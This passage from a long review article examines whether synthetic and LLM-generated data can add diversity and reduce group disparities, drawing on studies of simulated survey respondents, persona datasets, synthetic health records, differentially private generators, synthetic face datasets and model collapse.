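Developers often try to fix answers that vary too little by raising the temperature or by telling the model that real people hold mixed views. Bang and colleagues found that these methods make each simulated person less consistent, without making the simulated people reliably different from one another.

For example, suppose half of a group supports a policy and half opposes it, and each person would give the same answer if asked again. In a simulation of the group, every persona picks an answer at random. Both sets of answers split 50/50, so they get the same score on any diversity measure. But the simulated group has no stable supporters or opponents, and anyone looking for what its supporters have in common would find nothing.

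The difference between the real and simulated groups appears when each person is asked the same question twice. Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from stable differences between people, and it is 1 in the real group and 0 in the simulated one. In Bang and colleagues' tests with the Qwen model, answers produced with the usual remedies were only 33% to 59% as reliable as those of real respondents who answered the same questions ten days apart. A survey that simulated the same people twice would therefore show about twice as much change of opinion as really happened.

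### A million Koreans

Structured persona datasets can have the same fault as the 20 patients. In April 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of one million fictional Korean adults. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared its mix of sex, age group and province with the official population register. The share of every subgroup defined by those three attributes was within 1.81 percentage points of the register's figure, about the margin of error of a survey of 2,900 people. They call such a match necessary but not sufficient, because simulated answers can still be wrong within a correctly sized group.

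*Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) examined relations between attributes in the same dataset. The dataset's documentation states that sex, income, education and field of study influence a persona's occupation independently, with no interactions. Several real-world patterns were weaker in the dataset.

- Among real graduates, engineers and humanities graduates differ by 14.84 points in how often they work in the occupational class for plant and machine operators. Among the personas, they differ by 1.00 point.
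- The share of men in military service is between 1.1% and 1.7% at every age, against a baseline of 26% to 29% that Bae derived from conscription figures for young men.
- In male-dominated occupations, the share of women is two to three times the official figure.

The last result is harder to judge than the others. It passed or failed Bae's formal test depending on how he sorted job titles into official categories. Bae also points out that we can't tell from the figures whether a generator has lost a real pattern or avoids a stereotype by design. More women in these jobs might be welcome in pictures for a careers brochure, but in a simulated survey about discrimination at work, they would hide the situation the survey is meant to study.

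### Health records

In health data, a false relationship between variables can affect treatment. *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data* (Bhanot, Qi and colleagues, 2021) examined three published synthetic datasets, all made with a neural-network generator called HealthGAN. The synthetic intensive-care records had too few Black patients. The synthetic version of an American sleep survey had nearly the right share of every age group and sex, but it reproduced daily sleep patterns much better for people aged 15 to 24 than for people over 75.

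Bhanot and colleagues measured how well two series of daily averages matched by their correlation and by how often both moved in the same direction from one day to the next. The over-75s appeared badly represented on both measures. These measures probably overstate the error, because older people slept about the same amount every day, and when a series is nearly flat, tiny errors can reverse its day-to-day direction and sharply lower its correlation. The average amounts of sleep were close to the real ones for both age groups.

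The third dataset gives stronger evidence. It came from more than 280,000 insurance records of autistic children and tracked how often they had seven other kinds of diagnosis over five years. The synthetic version followed the trends well for white children, but for Asian children it did poorly on five of the seven, including seizures and psychiatric conditions. A researcher who used it to plan services could misjudge when Asian children would need them.

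Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, compared five generators on two health datasets and ran each one 150 times. BayesBoost, which finds patients whose outcomes are hard to predict and generates more records like theirs, best preserved fairness between groups. The neural-network generators often made fairness worse, but some of their data was poor for everyone. Classifiers trained on that data reached an accuracy of only about 0.55, compared with up to 0.88 for BayesBoost. The heart-disease dataset was itself synthetic, so the results from it show how well the generators copy another generator's output.

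### Why generated tables serve some groups worse

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, explain where such differences come from. For each group, they measure how much usefulness is lost when synthetic records replace real ones, using any measure that suits the purpose. If *L*(*k*) is the loss for group *k*, they call a generator fair when |*L*(*k*) − *L*(*s*)| is no greater than a chosen tolerance for every pair of groups *k* and *s*. This definition assumes the real data are sound, so a generator that perfectly copied an unjust dataset would count as fair.

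Unequal losses can arise when a generator is too simple for some groups. The generator MST, for example, links the columns of a table in a tree, so each column can depend directly on only one other. If an illness depends on age alone among men but on both age and number of pregnancies among women, MST can learn the first relation but not the second.

Another cause is sample size. If 20% of a group has an illness, an estimate from 10,000 records is typically off by 0.4 percentage points, and an estimate from 100 records by 4 points. A generator that learns one structure for everyone may also learn the one that fits the majority.

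Andrey and colleagues separated these causes using artificial tables with six columns. Cutting one group's share from half to a tenth made the non-private generators reproduce that group less faithfully. Giving the group more complex relations also made the results worse for that group when the generator was too simple to learn them, and the two effects added up.

Privacy protection is a third cause. Many generators satisfy differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing any one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. They do this by adding random noise to the statistics they learn from. The noise has to be large enough to hide one person, who changes a count by 1 whatever the group's size, so the same amount of noise distorts rates more in small groups. If the noise shifts a count by 10, the illness rate in a group of 10,000 with 2,000 ill members moves from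 20% to 20.1% or 19.9%. In a group of 100 with 20 ill members, it moves from 20% to 30% or 10%.

Andrey and colleagues tested this on nearly 490,000 American census records, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. The table gives results for AIM, one of the best generators they tried. Each figure is roughly the percentage of a group's records that would have to change for the synthetic data to match the real data, averaged over all pairs of columns. Strong privacy means *ε* = 1, and a smaller *ε* requires more noise.

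| Generator | Privacy | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | None | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| One for everyone | Strong | 2.9 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| One per group | None | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| One per group | Strong | 2.6 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

With one generator for everyone, the records of Black people were about three to four times as inaccurate as those of white people. Training a separate generator for each group removed most of the difference, because none had to share a structure with the majority. Strong privacy then cost white men 1 point and Black men 5, which left almost no benefit from the separate generators. (Noise didn't always hurt. The shared version of AIM was less accurate for Black people without privacy than with it, so details of the algorithm matter too.)

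More accurate synthetic records may still be worse training data. With MST and no privacy noise, using separate generators cut the inaccuracy of Black men's records from 16.0 to 6.9, but doubled the loss in predictive performance for Black men when a classifier was trained on the synthetic data.

*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) audited seven representative methods for generating tables and found that only two had been evaluated for fairness. It also warns that better diversity does not necessarily mean better fairness.

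### Scoring each group separately

An obvious fix is to compute the diversity score separately for each group, which catches some failures. If a developer adds 800 near-copies of one woman, the Vendi Score for women will be close to 1. The score would also be low for the women in the table of patients, whose ages barely differ. Wang and colleagues detected flattening in a similar way, by measuring variety within each identity.

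They also had human answers to compare with, and a developer needs them too. It is useful to compare synthetic and real members of the same group, with the same number of records from each. A score of 40 for one group and 60 for another doesn't show that the synthetic data understates the first group's variety, since that group's real members may have more in common.

#### Small groups

The number of records matters because small samples look less varied. If a group has ten equally common types of member, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include all ten, but a sample of ten will include about 6.5 of them on average. A developer can correct for this by repeatedly drawing samples the size of the smaller group from the larger one.

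That doesn't make the small group's own score more stable. Suppose 20% of women really have heart disease and a perfect generator produces ten women at a time. In 11% of batches no woman will be ill, and the effective number of disease states will be 1.00. In 12% of batches four or more will be ill, and the effective number will nearly always be 1.96 or higher. So the ten women in the table could have come from a perfect generator by chance, and a developer would need many more records to be sure that the rate was wrong.

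Published results have the same problem. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a concordance score for a survey simulator, where 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.85 for all 1,392 respondents (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.89) but 0.40 for the 215 conservatives (0.00 to 0.65). Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found that adding demographic details to a prompt tended to shift accuracy most in the smallest groups. One of their groups had four people, all farm owners. Many surveys have too few members of small or combined groups to test at all, and *Necessary for What?* (2026) suggests that flattening may be worse for these groups than for the groups that researchers can measure.

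Scoring each group also requires group labels, and a classifier that assigns them can make errors. A developer can avoid those errors by asking the generator for a member of a given group, but *Issues in Measuring the Fairness of Social Representation in Synthetic (Speech) Data* warns that this can flatten and stereotype the group.

#### Errors that raise the score

A group's score can also rise because its records are wrong, and some errors don't change the score at all. In the hospital example, doubling the women's disease rate from 20% to 40% raises their effective number of disease states from 1.65 to 1.96. Cutting the men's rate from 60% to 40% leaves their score at 1.96, since the formula gives the same result whichever state is more common.

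Implausible records also add variety. A record of a 30-year-old who has smoked for 40 years is unlike any real patient's, so including it makes a group look more diverse. Wang and colleagues saw this when they raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4. Its answers then contained more unusual word sequences than people's answers did, but only because they had become nonsense. GPT-4's answers were still less varied than the human ones on the three measures that depended on meaning.

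A per-group score is therefore a reasonable way to detect repetition. To check accuracy, a developer has to compare the rates and relations within each synthetic group with those among the group's real members, as Andrey and colleagues did. Real records are often scarce for small groups.

### Can generated data add diversity?

In *Cheap science, real harm*, Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin argues that no such repair can succeed. Birhane objects to replacing human participants with synthetic data, and in particular to the claim that this can "augment diversity". Large models learn mostly from data produced in a few rich countries. Birhane cites an audit of nearly 4,000 datasets in which Africa and South America were almost absent. The models then pull what they have learned towards an average. Synthetic data is "a model of a model", so generating more of it can't add the people the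 source left out or correct its stereotypes.

According to the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, processing a dataset can't increase the information it carries about the population it came from. A million generated records therefore can't contain more evidence about a group than the generator's sources did.

A source may contain the right attributes in the wrong proportions or combinations. Conditional generation, in which the developer specifies some attributes and the model fills in the rest, can change those proportions and combinations. For example, *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) presents a table generator that samples each group equally often, whatever its share of the training data. The generator still learns from that data what members of each group are like.

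Recombination can add a group missing from the data, but the accuracy of the new records depends on an assumption about how attributes interact. Suppose a disease affects 10% of younger men, 30% of older men and 5% of younger women in a dataset that includes no older women. A generator that assumes age triples the risk for everyone could create older women with a rate of 15%. If the disease becomes far more common in women after menopause, the true rate might be 40%, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. Adding these patients raises the diversity score, but their disease rate is a guess. The Korean personas show how such guesses go wrong when a generator combines attributes as if they were independent.

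Bang and colleagues' method is a good test of the reply. They gave each simulated person a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some stable disagreements with their party (more for people who follow politics less). They adjusted the results to match each party's overall answers among a separate half of the real respondents. With two open models and three surveys, the method reproduced the correlations between real people's opinions better than six alternatives when they compared all the methods at the same reliability. The errors were still larger than those between two samples of real people, and the gains on GPT-6.1-Sol were partial.

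So recombination can make simulated groups more realistic, but the added variety came from decades of research on how real voters think and from surveys of real people, not from the language model. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) similarly found that simulated people based on real survey answers about retirement were more varied than those based on demographics alone, and that only the survey-based ones reproduced the more complex interactions between attributes. These results support Birhane's view of where diversity has to come from, though generated data can still help spread known variety to places where records are scarce.

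Birhane's second objection is that replacing research participants with simulations takes away their chance to describe experiences that nobody else thought to ask about. Better simulation wouldn't solve this problem. One of Birhane's examples is a proposal from the United Nations University to use AI agents to simulate refugees in Chad and eastern Sudan. Even if the agents answered every question exactly as refugees would, no refugee would have had the chance to say that they were the wrong questions or to refuse to take part. Sh and colleagues argue that marginalised groups should be able to refuse.

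## Do models trained on more diverse data treat groups more equally?

Researchers have rarely measured a dataset's diversity score and a model's error rate for each group in the same experiment. Testing the bias claim requires both measurements, because its fourth premise is that models trained on more diverse data have more equal error rates across groups. Most relevant experiments either report only overall accuracy or change each group's share of the data without computing a diversity score. Their results are mixed, and the number of useful records from each group seems to explain them better than the variety of the whole dataset does.

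### The training test behind DCScore

Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on generated film reviews to see whether a higher DCScore goes with better performance. They had the larger of their two Llama 2 models write 3,000 reviews at each of three temperatures, once with instructions alone and once with four sample reviews in the prompt. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 2,100 reviews from each set to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

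| Prompt | Temperature | DCScore | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 0.2 | 482 | 89.10% |
| | 0.7 | 1,745 | 89.70% |
| | 1.2 | 2,082 | 90.37% |
| With four samples | 0.2 | 1,376 | 70.07% |
| | 0.7 | 1,958 | 73.19% |
| | 1.2 | 2,048 | 73.41% |

Accuracy rises with DCScore under both prompts, but not in proportion to it. With instructions alone, the first increase in temperature raised the score by 1,264 and accuracy by 0.60 points. The second raised the score by only 337 but accuracy by 0.67 points. The total gain of 1.27 points is about 23 more correct answers on a test set of 1,800 reviews, so chance may explain part of it.

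The model in the last row also had extra training. After 120 passes through the data, it was less accurate than the model trained on reviews from temperature 0.7. Zhu and colleagues thought this was because diverse data is harder to fit, so they trained the model for up to 360 passes, and its accuracy reached 73.41%. They mention no extra training for the other two models.

The test reviews were left over from the same generated sets. A model trained only on text from temperature 0.2 was therefore tested on many reviews unlike any in its training data, which favoured the models trained on more varied text. Variety may help with real reviews too, but this experiment didn't include any.

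The experiment had no demographic groups to compare, because the prompts specified a film genre, a sentiment and a length, and no real person wrote the reviews. Overall accuracy can't show how accurate a model would be for each group. If 90% of test reviews came from group A and 10% from group B, accuracy could rise from 90.0% to 91.6% for A and fall from 81.0% to 79.3% for B. Overall accuracy would then rise from 89.10% to 90.37%, as it did in the experiment, while the gap between the groups grew from 9.0 to 12.3 percentage points.

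### Chest X-rays with and without women

Sourget and colleagues measured both diversity and results by group, using X-rays of real patients. For each subset of Spanish X-rays whose diversity they had scored, they trained five models from scratch to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and tested them on patients they had held back. They report the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

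| Training set | X-rays | With the disease | Metadata similarity (lower is more diverse) | AUC, everyone | AUC, men | AUC, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 86,460 | 306 | 0.69 | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.802 |
| Women only | 42,823 | 110 | 0.76 | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| Men only | 43,625 | 196 | 0.83 | 0.813 | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| Philips scanner only | 43,047 | 270 | 0.80 | 0.652 | 0.674 | 0.616 |
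| Imaging Dynamics scanner only | 43,413 | 36 | 0.85 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.551 |

The men-only training set was less diverse than the full set by metadata and by all three Vendi Scores, but the models trained on it performed better for both sexes. Across the five training sets, the rank correlation between diversity and AUC was 0.4 for metadata and between 0 and 0.3 for the Vendi Scores.

Two other measures tracked AUC more closely. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of the training and test images, had a correlation of 0.7. It measures representativeness more than diversity, because it improves when the training set resembles the test set. The average similarity between the texts of the radiology reports had a correlation of 0.8, although all five of its values round to 0.52. With only five training sets, a correlation of 0.8 or more would arise by chance about once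 in 15 attempts.

The advantage of the men-only set could also be chance. It was 0.010 in AUC for women, and the test set included only 27 X-rays of women with the disease. If a model ranked one of those 27 last instead of first, the AUC for women would fall by 0.037. The disease was also slightly more common in the men-only set, at 0.45% of X-rays against 0.35% in the full set. This may have made the disease easier to learn, although the full set had more cases.

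The scanner is a more serious problem. Each of the two scanners produced about half of the X-rays, but the Philips scanner produced 270 of the 306 disease cases in the training set and 74 of the 77 in the test set. A program that recognised only the scanner would reach an AUC of about 0.73 on this test. The models trained on everyone reached 0.796 overall but only 0.636 on Philips X-rays, where knowing the scanner doesn't help. Models trained only on Philips X-rays reached 0.607 on the same images. So adding X-rays from the second scanner raised the overall AUC by 0.144 but raised the AUC on Philips X-rays by only 0.029. Sourget and colleagues call this shortcut learning, because the models rely on a clue that has nothing to do with the illness.

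The gap between the sexes was small for most training sets. It was 0.008 when the model was trained on everyone, 0.012 when trained only on women and 0.005 when trained only on men, so leaving out all the women did not widen it. This fits the radiology resident's view that disease looks the same in both sexes. The result may not carry over to attributes that change how a disease looks, as skin tone does in dermatology. The gap also measures only how well the model ranks patients. A hospital using the model has to choose a cut-off score, and the share of ill patients missed at that score could still differ between the sexes.

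The study shows that a less diverse training set can serve both sexes about as well as a more diverse one. It can't isolate the effect of diversity, because its training sets also differ in size, disease rate and mix of scanners.

### Synthetic data aimed at named groups

Other researchers generate records for particular groups and check how a model treats those groups. In medicine, *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023) covers generated images of tissue samples, chests and skin. The fairness gains in its title apply when a classifier is used on data unlike its training data, such as images from another hospital. Face recognition allows more detailed comparisons because several public tests sort photographs by ethnicity or skin tone.

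#### Balanced faces against random faces

In *Quality-Diversity Generative Sampling for Learning with Synthetic Data*, Chang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) generated faces with StyleGAN2. Random inputs produced dark-skinned faces only 9.4% of the time. Their method searches for inputs that produce good pictures across the full range of four attributes: masculine to feminine, light to dark skin, short to long hair, and people in their 20s to people in their 50s. They measured these attributes with CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a text. The method raised the share of dark-skinned faces to 25.2%.

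Chang and colleagues distinguish "measured diversity" of this kind, along attributes the user names, from "unmeasured diversity", meaning any distance between outputs. A general diversity score measures the second kind.

They trained face-recognition models on 50,000 of these faces, each in nine versions, and then on real photographs. The comparison models had either no synthetic faces or 50,000 random ones. The real photographs came from either CASIA, a mostly light-skinned collection, or BUPT, a racially balanced one. The models then had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

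| Real photographs | Synthetic faces | Dark-skinned | Light-skinned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA | None | 88.08% | 94.05% | 5.97 |
| | Random | 88.69% | 94.67% | 5.98 |
| | Balanced | 88.94% | 94.62% | 5.68 |
| BUPT | None | 96.22% | 97.58% | 1.36 |
| | Random | 96.17% | 97.82% | 1.65 |
| | Balanced | 96.32% | 97.80% | 1.48 |

Comparing balanced faces with random ones separates the effect of balance from the effect of more data. With CASIA, balanced faces raised accuracy for dark-skinned people by 0.86 points, and random faces raised it by 0.61. Random faces helped light-skinned people just as much, so the gap between the groups stayed the same. Balanced faces narrowed the gap by about 0.3 points, roughly twice the standard error.

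With BUPT, the gap was slightly wider after training on either kind of synthetic face. Training on balanced faces raised accuracy for both groups, but slightly more for light-skinned people.

Two other changes narrowed the gap much more than the synthetic faces did. Switching from CASIA to BUPT cut it from 5.97 to 1.36 points, although BUPT is several times larger as well as better balanced. Replacing the standard training objective with one that gives more weight to difficult photographs cut the gap on CASIA from 9.1 to 6.0 points without synthetic data.

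#### SynthFaces

In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) trained a face-recognition model entirely on balanced synthetic faces. Their generator creates an identity to match a given race, gender and age band. They requested equal shares of each and produced 500,000 pictures of 10,000 invented people.

They compared the model with two others trained on synthetic faces, Vec2Face and HyperFace. For their main fairness measure, they set each model's threshold so that it wrongly accepts 0.1% of pairs showing different people. They then divide the share of same-person pairs that the model misses in each racial group by the share it misses overall. A ratio of 1 means a group fares no worse than average. The table gives the ratio for the worst-served group and the accuracy, both averaged over five standard tests. The last column shows the difference in accuracy between groups on a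 separate test with equal numbers from each group.

| Training data | Accuracy | Worst group's miss ratio | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Face | 93.5% | 1.53 | 8.7 points |
| HyperFace | 88.4% | 1.28 | 6.8 points |
| SynthFaces | 76.4% | 1.10 | 4.3 points |

SynthFaces scores as the fairest dataset on both measures but is by far the least accurate, and the three datasets rank in opposite order on accuracy and fairness. A ratio can make a poor model look fair. A model that misses 5% of genuine pairs overall and 7.65% in the worst-served group has a ratio of 1.53. If another model misses 80% overall and 88% in that group, its ratio is only 1.10, although it misses the group's pairs more than eleven times as often. The second model's ratio can't exceed 1.25, because a model can't miss more than 100% of any group's pairs. At the strict threshold Karpukhin and colleagues set, a model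 with 76% accuracy probably misses a large share of genuine pairs.

Karpukhin and colleagues attribute their model's low accuracy partly to its early stage of training, and synthetic data can give higher accuracy than real photographs. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 synthetic face datasets. The best, VariFace, gave an accuracy of 95.67%, compared with 94.70% for the real photographs in CASIA. The paper also compared results across four ethnic groups and concluded that synthetic data inherits limited biases but gives developers more control over them.

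The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance either, because the SynthFaces model used a different network from the Vec2Face model and was trained on about 200,000 more pictures. A fairer baseline would use the same network and an unbalanced set of the same size from the same generator.

A second SynthFaces experiment avoids the problem of low accuracy. Karpukhin and colleagues used SynthFaces pictures to train LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to identify the gender, race and age of the people shown. Its accuracy rose from 64.5% to 79.7%. The average gap between groups, such as the difference in how well it judged the age of men and women, fell from 17.6 to 13.8 points. Training on Vec2Face pictures in the same style widened the gap to 26.3 points and lowered accuracy to 55.9%. This is better evidence that SynthFaces pictures can improve accuracy and equality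 together. But each model was tested on generated pictures like those it had trained on, so the experiment didn't measure the error gap on real people.

### Accuracy gains that did not reduce disparity

Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, used synthetic pictures that varied in sharpness but not in the people they showed. Security cameras often capture faces only a few dozen pixels wide, and labelled pictures of that kind are scarce. The researchers shrank ordinary training photographs to 56 or 28 pixels, enlarged them again and trained a small recognition model on the results.

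On real low-resolution faces, training on the 56-pixel pictures raised the share of people the model identified correctly on its first attempt from 59.7% to 61.4%. Training on either size also improved accuracy on most standard tests with sharp photographs.

Luevano and colleagues then measured how often each model mistook two different people for the same person in each of four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They summarised the differences with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all groups have the same rate and grows as the rates become more unequal. The table shows the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

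| Test pictures | Training pictures | African | Caucasian | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Sharp | 0.74% | 0.07% | 0.37 |
| | 56 pixels | 1.10% | 0.03% | 0.36 |
| | 28 pixels | 1.37% | 0.00% | 0.39 |
| 56 pixels | Sharp | 0.77% | 0.03% | 0.41 |
| | 56 pixels | 0.90% | 0.00% | 0.33 |
| | 28 pixels | 1.31% | 0.03% | 0.41 |
| 28 pixels | Sharp | 0.33% | 0.00% | 0.42 |
| | 56 pixels | 0.60% | 0.00% | 0.45 |
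| | 28 pixels | 0.64% | 0.03% | 0.31 |

The Gini coefficient was lower than with training on sharp photographs in three cases, higher in two and the same in one. Luevano and colleagues conclude that the gains in accuracy did not lead to less disparity.

The false-match rate for the African group rose in all six cases, so the rates look worse than the Gini coefficient alone would indicate. In the last row, the coefficient improved from 0.42 to 0.31 even though the African group's rate nearly doubled, because the Asian and Indian rates rose even faster and made the four groups' rates more alike.

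The counts behind these figures are small. Each group had about 3,000 pairs of different people, so a rate of 0.33% means ten false matches. The comparison by group also covers only false matches, and a model that makes more of these can miss fewer genuine matches. Still, a higher rate of false matches can harm people whom the police might confuse with a suspect.

### Why extra data helps some groups and not others

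Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model a group's error with a formula that helps to explain these results:

error for group *g* ≈ *σ*²/(*n_g*)^*p* + *τ*²/*n*^*q* + *δ*

Here *n_g* is the number of training records from the group and *n* is the total number of training records. The exponents *p* and *q* set how quickly extra records reduce the error. The first term covers what a model can learn only from the group's own records, and the second covers what it can learn from anyone's records. The last term, *δ*, is error that no amount of data removes. The values of *σ*, *τ* and *δ* can differ between groups.

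Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 records from groups A and B, with *σ*² = 1, *τ*² = 2, *δ* = 0.05 and both exponents equal to ½.

| Records from B | Error for A | Error for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0% | 17.0% | 9.0 points |
| 400 | 8.0% | 12.0% | 4.0 points |
| 1,600 | 8.1% | 9.5% | 1.4 points |
| 5,000 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 0 |

The first 300 extra records from group B narrow the gap by 5 points, and the last 3,400 narrow it by only 1.4. Group A loses very little because it still has thousands of records.

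Rolf and colleagues also prove that if the groups have the same *σ*, *τ* and *δ*, error across the whole population is lowest when a minority's share of the records is larger than its share of the population. If group B is 10% of the population in this example, its best share of the records is about 19%. Extra records from small groups can therefore improve overall accuracy as well as equality.

A developer who can't collect more records can give a small group's existing records more weight in training. Rolf and colleagues found that this can help, but less than having a better mix of records. If a few people's records get most of the weight, the model's estimates depend heavily on who those people happen to be.

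The formula fits the face experiments fairly well. Random synthetic faces increase *n*, which can help every group without closing the gap between them. Balanced sets of synthetic faces also add more dark-skinned people, which matters less when the real photographs already include many, as BUPT's do. Shrinking photographs doesn't change how many people from each group the model learns from, so there was little reason to expect it to narrow the disparities in the low-resolution study.

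The last term, *δ*, limits how far the error can fall. If *δ* is 0.10 for group B and 0.05 for group A, an equal split gives errors of 13.4% and 8.4%, and more data of the same kind can't remove the 5-point difference. Poor labels or a task that is harder for one group could cause this.

#### When group shares don't matter

The first term can also be close to zero. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* with chest X-rays, pictures of skin lesions, online comments and coloured digits. For each attribute, such as sex or age, they made 11 training sets of the same size and raised one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

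For some groups, accuracy did not depend on their share of the training data. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether its training set contained no older patients or only older patients. But for skin pictures, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the training set had no images from that source.

Alloula and colleagues then tested whether extra records helped a group most when it was rare in the earlier training data, when the model had been doing badly on it, or when one diagnosis was much more common than the other within it. None of these three common explanations consistently predicted which groups would benefit. For example, patients with support devices appeared in less than 20% of the earlier X-rays, but adding more of their X-rays did not improve the results for them.

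Their explanation is based on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it converts records into. If ill men and ill women have nearly the same representations, and so do healthy men and healthy women, what the model learns from one sex applies to the other. If the representations are far apart, it must be trained on examples of both. They prove a version of this for models in which only the last layer changes during training. Across their datasets, sensitivity to a group's share of the training data rose with the distance between representations.

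Their experiments are limited because the models had already trained on a random part of the same collection, which probably included members of the group whose share was later cut to 0%. Sourget and colleagues trained their X-ray models from scratch, and the versions trained only on men still worked for women, which is stronger evidence that sex makes little difference to that task. Alloula and colleagues also cite two studies in which accuracy on women's medical images stayed the same, and sometimes fell, as the share of women in the training data increased.

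#### When balanced data still gives a biased model

Equal numbers of men and women in the training data can also leave a gender bias in place, as *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) argues for image-recognition models. Suppose a set of cooking photographs shows 500 men and 500 women, but most of the women are in kitchens and most of the men are at barbecues. A model can learn to associate kitchens with women, and then misclassify a man in a kitchen. The developer has balanced gender within the activity but not within each setting, and there may be many such settings that nobody has labelled.

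Balancing works much better when the developer has identified the misleading association. Chang and colleagues tested this with red and blue shapes. In the most biased version of their data, 98% of the pictures showed red triangles or blue squares, so a classifier could tell the shapes apart by colour. They added generated pictures to balance the colours across the shapes, which improved accuracy on a balanced test by up to about 27%. They knew that colour was the problem and that only two attributes mattered. With faces, the same method narrowed the gap by a fraction of a point.

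### Separating group counts from the diversity score

Rolf and colleagues use "diverse" to describe data with enough records from each group, and their formula contains no diversity score. Evidence that group counts reduce the error gap therefore doesn't show that a higher diversity score would reduce it. A dataset's diversity score can fall as its groups become more equally represented. Karpukhin and colleagues generated 1,000 faces with FLUX.2, an image generator, using a generic prompt, and 1,000 more using prompts that cycled through demographic groups. The second set was far closer to equal shares, but its faces were more alike, with the average distance from each face to its nearest neighbour falling from 0.257 to 0.201.

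A diversity score for each group could still help show how much a model can learn from that group's records, because it can reveal near-copies. If 1,500 of group B's 1,600 records are near-copies of the other 100, a model learns little more from all 1,600 than from the 100 alone, and group B's error will be closer to 17% than to 9.5%.

The findings of Alloula and colleagues suggest another possible use for diversity scores. Group shares matter most when a model's representations separate the groups, and a diversity score computed from the same representations would tend to rise when a missing group is added to the data. The score would then be sensitive to group shares only when they affect the model's errors. This is an inference that none of these studies tested. Developers would also need representations from the model they are training, whereas most diversity scores use a general-purpose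 embedding.

Even then, the score would respond to every other difference the representations capture. Adding X-rays from the second scanner to the Philips ones raised the Vendi Score on raw pixels and edge patterns, but it also let the models predict the diagnosis from the scanner.

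## Repeated training on generated data

Developers sometimes train a model on generated data, use that model to generate more data, and train the next model on the result. Small losses that hardly matter in one round can then build up. This is the strongest mechanism behind the bias claim, because a generator that keeps losing rare outputs can lose both variety and examples of small demographic groups.

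### How rare cases disappear

Researchers call this process model collapse. The standard account, given in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), has four steps.

1. A model learns from a limited number of records, in which some rare types are scarce or absent by chance.
2. The model generates a new dataset. Chance removes more rare types, and settings such as a low temperature favour the common ones.
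3. A new model trains on that dataset and learns its shares as if they were the real ones.
4. The cycle repeats, and each model can learn only from what the previous one kept.

Repeated training on generated data loses rare types even when the generator is perfect. Suppose each model exactly reproduces the share of each type in its training data and generates 100 records to train the next model. A type with a 1% share is missing from those records with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. Its share is then zero, and no later model can bring it back without new data. The chance that it has disappeared is 53% after two rounds, about 73% after five and about 84% after ten.

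Chance alone doesn't favour the majority on average. If many developers ran this process, the type would disappear in most cases but grow to about 6% in the few where it survived ten rounds, so its average share would stay at 1%. But a small group is more likely to disappear than a large one because its share starts much closer to zero, and once it disappears it can't recover.

Small groups are less likely to vanish from larger datasets. With 10,000 records per round, a group that makes up 1% of the data has almost no chance of vanishing in one round. But a trait found in 1% of that group's members, or one record in 10,000, has a 37% chance of vanishing. A group can therefore keep its share of the data while losing much of its variety.

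A generator that overproduces common outputs makes rarer ones less frequent in datasets of any size. For example, a model might continue a sentence about a doctor with "she" 30% of the time. If the developer samples at a temperature of 0.9 in every round, and each new model learns the resulting shares exactly, "she" falls to 19% after five rounds and 8% after ten. *Data Feedback Loops* (2023) similarly links the growth of bias to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

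### What real data changes

Collapse is not inevitable. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), whether it happens also depends on how good the first model is, how much real data stays in the training set and how the size of that set changes. If 50 of the 100 records in each round are new real ones, a vanished type has a 39% chance of returning in the next round.

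Keeping old data also helps. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies for data that follow a bell curve. If each round's output replaces the previous data, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. If the developer keeps the original real data and adds each round's output of 100 records to it, the variance settles on average at about 98% of its original value.

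Filtering can undo the protection that comes from keeping all the old data. Qiao and colleagues prove that collapse returns if the developer keeps only the generated records closest to a narrow target. A hospital could cause this by accident if it selected generated patient records by their similarity to those of its own patients. Results from image generators are mixed. When the reference set was skewed, images chosen by three existing filters covered less of the range of real pictures than randomly chosen images did on one dataset, but as much or more on two others.

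### When the rare cases are people

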